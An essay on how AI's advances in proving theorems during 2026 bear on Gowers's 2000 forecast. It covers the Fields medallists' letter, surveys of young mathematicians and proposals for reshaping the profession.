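Vinogradov's theorem says that there is some N beyond which every odd number is the sum of three primes. Its denial says that for every N, some larger odd number is not. Logically, Vinogradov refuted a statement about every N by finding one N for which it is false, but nobody would call that N a counterexample. His main task was to show that an arbitrary large odd number is the sum of three primes, and N is almost incidental. To classify a result, we therefore have to ask what the mathematician was looking for.

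The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* reports that Gowers preferred to call the non-sofic group, one of the August results, a first example rather than a counterexample, because he doubted that many experts had strongly believed that all groups were sofic. He thought that LLMs were well suited to finding examples because they can draw on a great deal of knowledge and make huge numbers of attempts, but that they lacked a "nose", the sense of when an approach is getting somewhere and when to drop it. Published proofs leave out the dead ends, so LLMs have few examples of that judgement to learn from.

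The autumn's results weakened the pattern Gowers had noticed, in which AI succeeded by finding an example or construction. The Navier-Stokes result fits the pattern, since a single flow that blows up is enough to settle the problem. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not fit, because it covers infinitely many zeros, and neither does the lower bound for matrix multiplication, which covers every possible method. The Unique Games Conjecture is harder to place because it is a general statement about computational difficulty, but its proof depends on a new construction.

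We learn less from these results about the "nose". A person, Alpöge, chose the simpler setting to start from, and that is just the kind of judgement Gowers had in mind. Gowers said he would accept that an LLM had cleared the hurdle when it produced a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, a relative of the question about evenly spaced numbers in his 2000 essay. It will be hard to judge how surprising the Riemann proof is until people understand it. Tao (2026) said in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that, on a very early look, the proof appeared to use the full power of modern work in the surrounding fields.

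Gowers also argued that machines this fast would be producing a flood of results if they were better than people at everything. That argument was sound in August, but two months later OpenAI's 377 results looked very much like a flood, so it no longer shows that people are ahead at something. The results don't show that machines are better at everything either, because a very fast machine that was good at only some kinds of problem could also produce hundreds of them.

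### What people could still do better

Evidence of a human advantage would be theorems that people can prove and machines can't, and by December 2026 good examples were hard to find. One candidate appeared on the same day as Alpöge's proof, when Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of a generalized Riemann hypothesis, which Masullo had written without AI. About eight hours later, Torres reports, Vakil added that several people using AI models had found problems in it. The many problems that remain open, including more than 600 on the main list of Erdős's questions when Quanta counted them, aren't evidence of a human advantage, because people haven't solved them either.

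The evidence that computers beat the best mathematicians at nearly every stated problem is therefore strong but incomplete, because the companies choose which results to announce and no one has tested the best models and the best people on the same broad set of open problems. The weaker claim, that computers beat most mathematicians at many stated problems, is much easier to accept. Goldberg, who works on the border of mathematics and computer science, had not believed it until the end of July. By September she was describing difficult problems that models had solved from one prompt, including some she had failed to solve herself.

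The case that people still do better than AI is stronger for work other than proving given statements. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI (2026) tested six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. These tasks were not pure mathematics, but mathematicians also have to choose a direction and recognize what matters. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis describes a theorem from his own research that he knew was true as soon as he thought of it. He found it straightforward to state and prove, and the hard part had come earlier. Goldberg doubts that AI will ever supply the key ideas that mathematics needs, though she admits that she did not foresee what it can already do.

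Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that Jacob Tsimerman announced on 23 July 2026, just after receiving a Fields Medal, that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. He thought that within a few years people would be unable to compete with AI at the kind of problem-solving he specialized in. Nothing that happened in the next four months suggests that he expected this too soon.

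### Did the middle stage happen?

The period Gowers had forecast did arrive, and within the years he had suggested, but it was short. In early 2023, when Thomas Bloom used ChatGPT to write the code for his website of Erdős problems, getting its help with the mathematics still seemed a distant possibility. By the end of 2025, according to The Algorithmic Bridge, AI was better at mathematics than students but worse than professors. It was useful but often wrong. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* cites a database in which only 1 or 2% of AI attempts on these problems succeeded.

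Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes the stage at its height in April. The mathematician Gómez-Serrano estimated that he spent about two-thirds of his time using AI, and Tao said that the models were good at searching long lists of problems for easy ones. Used this way, the models were close to the machine Gowers had imagined, which helped a great deal without doing anything particularly clever.

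The unit distance result in May was clever by any reasonable standard, and over the summer the threat to mathematicians also became hard to deny. Noga Alon, who had solved a few dozen Erdős problems, stopped trying to solve them because "there is no point anymore". If the middle stage began in 2025, when LLMs became useful for research, and ended between May and September 2026, it lasted less than two years. Alpöge's months of work with Claude still resemble the conversation in the 2000 essay, in which a mathematician directs and a computer tries things, but Claude also supplied some of the crucial ideas.

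## What the forecast said would become of mathematicians

Gowers closed his forecast by predicting that mathematicians' job would be to learn to use theorem-proving machines well and to look for interesting applications for them. He wrote that this would be a valuable skill but "would hardly be pure mathematics as we ...".

One can accept the prediction and reject the judgement. If the purpose of pure mathematics is to find proofs, people will have no part in it once machines find them all, but if it has some other purpose, people could leave the proofs to machines and carry on. A February 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity also treated the future of mathematics and the future of mathematicians as separate questions.

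The blogger sowa thought that mathematics itself would end if mathematicians lost their jobs, because nobody would be left to invent new definitions, which sowa valued above theorems. In the posts collected with *About some ways to work in mathematics*, sowa credited Grothendieck's search for a cohomology theory and Daniel Quillen's search for the higher K-functors, another algebraic tool, with "perhaps a half of really good mathematics after 1950". Sowa also wrote that conjectures had always been a main stimulus for new definitions. In 2013 sowa added that mathematicians get their inspiration from proofs, so any area in which computers produced and checked the proofs would soon die out.

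One of Sowa's examples shows that a computer-assisted proof need not end human work on a problem. The physicist Mitchell Feigenbaum used computer experiments to conjecture what happens when certain functions are applied repeatedly. Oscar Lanford proved the conjecture with a computer's help, but only for a restricted class of functions. Dennis Sullivan then proved it without a computer and without the restrictions. Sowa thought this remarkable because mathematicians usually abandon a problem, and sometimes the whole area, after a computer-assisted proof, a pattern that a single case can't refute.

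Sowa also accused Gowers of assuming that all mathematicians start from a problem, and contrasted him with Michael Atiyah, who said in a 1984 interview that he had never started with any goal except understanding mathematics. But Gowers knew about this other way of working, and quoted the same interview at length in *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*, an essay he also published in 2000.

### Solving problems and understanding mathematics

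In that essay Gowers divided mathematicians by which of two statements they agree with more: that the point of solving problems is to understand mathematics better, or that the point of understanding mathematics is to become better at solving problems. He wrote that most mathematicians see some truth in both, but few agree with them equally. Atiyah, a theory-builder, would have preferred the first, and Erdős, a problem-solver, the second. Gowers thought it obvious that mathematics needs both kinds of people.

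Gowers's main purpose was to defend combinatorics, which many theory-builders regarded as a heap of unrelated puzzles. He argued that its important ideas are general principles that people pick up from proofs and that rarely appear as theorems. One of his examples was a result of Erdős about joining every pair of points with a red or blue line. With 32 points, there are about 64.5 million ways to choose ten. Any ten have 45 lines between them, and if a coin toss decides the colour of each line, the chance that all 45 are the same colour is 2 in 2^45. The expected number of single-coloured sets of ten is about 0.000004. Since this is less than 1, some colouring must have no such set, although the argument doesn't show how to find that colouring. The same calculation works for sets of k points among 2^(k/2) points.

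Few people need to know this fact about 32 points, but the result is famous because mathematicians learned from it to try a random choice when a problem seems to call for something evenly spread out. Gowers wrote that once you know this principle, some problems go from impossible to almost trivial.

This helps explain why his forecast was so bleak. A problem-solver studies a proof partly to solve the next problem, and has less reason to study it if a machine will solve that one too. A theory-builder can still study the machine's proof to understand the subject, if the proof is readable.

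Twenty-five Fields medallists took the theory-builders' side in a public letter on 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI's Navier-Stokes announcement. Tao (2026) published the text in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* and said it grew out of a week of discussions among the signatories. The medallists wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the primary goal of conceptual understanding. A solution to a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new ideas. Other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify those ideas for years, until a student could learn them from a textbook. The medallists feared that AI companies, which use famous problems as benchmarks, would produce answers too fast for any of this to happen. They also complained that rushed announcements left no time to write up the work properly or credit earlier mathematicians.

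Martin Hairer, one of the signatories, had been much calmer in February. Computational Complexity quotes him calling mathematics "quite 'safe'" because he had seen no plausible example of an LLM producing a genuinely new idea. The letter he signed seven months later begins by acknowledging that LLMs can solve major problems in many fields.

Gowers agreed with much of the letter and accepted that mathematics was in crisis, but he did not sign. His explanation, published on 17 September, begins with a story that supports the medallists. When he was about eleven, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with the case that no two positive cubes add up to a cube. He wrote out the gaps between successive cubes, hoping to see why none of them was a cube. The gaps between 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 are 7, 19, 37 and 61. The gaps between those are 12, 18 and 24, and after that every gap is 6. He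 noticed that nth powers always lead to a constant in this way, and that the constant is n!. He never proved the theorem, but when he later studied such sequences at school, he understood them much better because he had found the pattern himself.

He objected to the idea that understanding is everyone's "primary goal". Referring to *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*, he described a spectrum from people who most want to solve problems to people who most want to understand. He did not want to tell a large fraction of mathematicians, himself included, that their temperament was "wrong", and he worried that the community might become bitterly divided. Anticipating suspicion, he disclosed that OpenAI had given him early access to some models and free use of others, but had never paid him.

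He reads the letter fairly, since the medallists did rank the two aims. But defending the problem-solvers' temperament does not ensure that they will have problems to solve. Gowers called the range of attitudes a good thing "up to now" but said the future was much less certain.

Bessis had explained in the spring why the two aims were so hard to separate. Mathematicians created value by inventing concepts, but the profession rewarded them for theorems. This worked because solving a big conjecture nearly always required a new concept, so the theorem was evidence of the concept. Bessis himself became known for solving a classical problem, the K(π,1) conjecture for finite complex reflection groups, but he thought the definitions that made the solution possible were the better work, and he never formally published the paper that contained them. A theorem is no longer good evidence of a new concept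 once a machine can prove theorems without producing concepts that people can use.

Bessis also quotes Peter Scholze, one of the letter's signatories, who cares most about definitions. Scholze says that nobody can find the right definitions by pure thought, and that mathematicians have to find problems that can't be solved without them. This supports sowa's worry, because people who stop working on hard problems may also stop finding good definitions.

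### Who still wants the job?

*The AI dissenter viewpoint* (tasmin) raises the fear that early-career mathematicians will leave en masse within five years. The best evidence on their intentions is *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026), a survey by Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, three mathematicians at MIT. It reports the answers of 268 people at nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States. About 85% were graduate students and the rest were postdocs. The online form was open from 17 September to 8 October 2026.

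In one survey, 69.9% of respondents said their probability of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) reports that 9% said it had risen, 76% expected AI to make a tenure-track job harder to get, and 77% felt less motivated to do research.

These numbers are a better measure of mood than of how many people will leave. Respondents reported only the direction of the change, so someone whose chance of staying fell from 90% to 85% counts the same as someone who had almost decided to leave. The form spread through department mailing lists, word of mouth and group chats, and worried people may have been more likely to fill it in. Brandenberger and colleagues called the survey an informal temperature check. Nearly all the answers came before OpenAI's release of 6 October, and all of them came before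 the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

The written answers are more revealing about Gowers's prediction. Some respondents feared there would be no jobs. One imagined an administrator choosing between hiring a postdoc for $40,000 a year and giving a professor $2,000 worth of AI use. Others worried about what the remaining work would be like. One did not enjoy the "maximum AI" version of mathematics and might prefer to leave, and another thought the human role was shifting to "just explaining". However, one respondent found it equally plausible that AI would increase the demand for mathematicians, because more would be needed to keep up with it.

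Senior mathematicians were discussing the same questions. On 29 October the Royal Society in London brought together more than 300 mathematicians and others, according to Number 10's blog post *The Royal Society recognizes the knowledge production problem* (2026), which quotes the society's summary. The agenda included human understanding, publishing and professional recognition. Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?* reports that Ben Green, who convened the meeting with Jon Keating, opened it by saying that a golden age was possible but that "much of what we value is under threat".

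### Proposals for a different profession

Most of the proposals start from the idea that proofs are no longer scarce. In *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI*, a draft plan for the Netherlands, Brune and van Erven (2026) borrow Tao's phrase "proof abundance". They want mathematicians to explain results, explore the mathematics around a theorem and build shared libraries of formal proofs, and they want people to remain responsible for judging what a result is worth.

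The most detailed plan is by Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), two members of MIT's mathematics department. In *Mathematics of the Future*, they expect AI to reorient the profession rather than make it obsolete. Mathematicians would use AI to explore new areas, interpret what it finds and repair errors in the existing literature. This is fairly close to the job Gowers predicted, and Etingof and Gerovitch accept that people may take a secondary role in discovery. They disagree with him about what to call that job, because they see discovering truths as only one function of mathematics, alongside its place in human culture, its applications and its value in training people to think.

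They also want to end what they call the "ownership culture", in which a mathematician's standing depends on publications and on proving things first. If an LLM can produce a decent result within an hour, a list of papers is weak evidence of ability, so departments should give more weight to talks, discussion, oral examination and mentoring. This would deal with the problem Bessis identified, but Bessis also credits the old system with limiting nepotism and arbitrary decisions, since a theorem is true whoever proved it. A committee's impression of a conversation is much easier to bias. Gowers warned in 2000 that mathematicians from one culture often make decisions about careers in the other. A committee that hired for conceptual understanding could easily undervalue a problem-solver.

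In October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard and also called for new incentives. In Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), they recommended prioritizing training and funding for young mathematicians and crediting people for their part in large collaborations. They acknowledged that the changes might temporarily add to faculty's burden.

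In *Mathematics is a subject for the young*, Buckmaster (2026) argued that senior mathematicians have a duty to protect the ideas of students and postdocs. An incident in the MIT survey shows why those ideas might need protection. A research group described unfinished work to a visiting student, who then sent the group's leader an AI-generated proof of one of the problems. Another respondent wanted supervisors to keep giving suitable problems to PhD students even when ChatGPT could solve them. That respondent's first paper came from a tedious calculation, through which the respondent also found a mentor.

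It is still unclear who will pay mathematicians. Etingof and Gerovitch point out that universities can't easily divert endowments reserved for mathematics, that universities change slowly and that students still want human teachers. These are good reasons to expect some posts to survive for a while, though the first two would apply even if nobody needed mathematicians. Their argument that people must still choose the questions is weaker, because they concede that AI may eventually do this better too. Avigad (2026), in *The Future of Mathematics*, is more confident that the subject will thrive, arguing that people need mathematics to use AI safely and keep control of their own decisions.

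*Navigating the AI crisis* (Aougab, 2026) argues that if mathematical truth were all that mattered, a society should divide its mathematics budget according to how much truth each recipient can produce, whether the recipient is a person, a computer model or anything else. Aougab rejects the premise because he considers mathematics a human practice by definition. Machines cannot take over mathematics if it is defined this way, however many theorems they prove, but a university or government that wants only the theorems has no reason to adopt that definition.
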